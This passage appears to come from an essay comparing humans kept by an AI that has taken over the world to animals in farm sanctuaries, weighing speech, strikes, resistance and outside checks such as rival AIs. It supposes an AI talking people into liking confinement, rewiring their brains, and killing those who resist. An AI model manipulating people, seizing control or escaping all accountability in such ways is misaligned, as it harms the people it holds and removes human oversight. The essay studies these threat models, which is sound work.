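Humans kept by an AI ought to have some advantages over sanctuary animals. A sanctuary keeper has to infer which herd a cow wants to join from her behaviour at a gate, but a person can say which group they want to join and why. People could also elect representatives who understood the discussion, which the cows at VINE's barn meetings do not.

But a keeper can understand a wish and still ignore it. Botton Village's residents could speak, yet inspectors found that they had too little say in their own care. Speech also gives the keeper a way to influence the residents. An AI that understood people well might talk them into liking their confinement, which no keeper can do with a hen. Greenblatt counts it as equivalent to death if an AI rewires people's brains so that they approve of it, but gentle persuasion over thirty years would be much harder to classify.

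Refusal works best against a keeper who wants something. In another of Thompson's cases, an all-powerful AI has only one chance to take what people produce. People make just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal, so the AI must pay in advance if it wants more. This kind of strike might work against a farmer, but it would be useless against an AI that kept people out of kindness or curiosity, because they would have no output to withhold. People would therefore have the most bargaining power when kept for their output, which is also the motive that gives them the least security in old age.

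A keeper who sees three cows leaning on a fence repairs the fence, but an AI that sees people organising to resist may decide that they are too dangerous to keep. If Levin is right that resistance leads to extermination, the survivors in a reserve are likely to be people who never resisted or were no longer able to.

The first humans kept by an AI would remember governing themselves, and losing that might be worse for them than anything a sanctuary imposes, since a hen from a battery cage has no better life to miss. Their grandchildren might say they were perfectly happy, but this could be an adaptive preference, like that of a formerly caged hen who won't leave the barn. Her keeper can test her preference by leaving the door open. The AI could test the grandchildren's preference only by letting some of them govern themselves long enough to get good at it, and respecting their decision if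 they refused to come back.

Sanctuary residents have some weak outside protection. Police can enforce cruelty laws, an accreditor can withdraw its approval, and donors who hear of neglect can stop giving. An AI that had taken over the world would answer to no one. Thompson suggests it might bind itself to fixed rules, but only because people would produce more if they trusted it. Rival AIs would offer better protection. In his model, people who can move to a rival's territory are safer, because an AI that takes too much from them loses them. No sanctuary resident has that option, and people would have it only if several AIs shared power and at least one would accept refugees.

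If Greenblatt's aliens existed and wanted proof that the humans they were paying for were alive and well, they might act as another kind of check. But they could confirm that people are healthy without asking whether those people have any say in how they live. Accreditors' visits to sanctuaries have much the same limitation.
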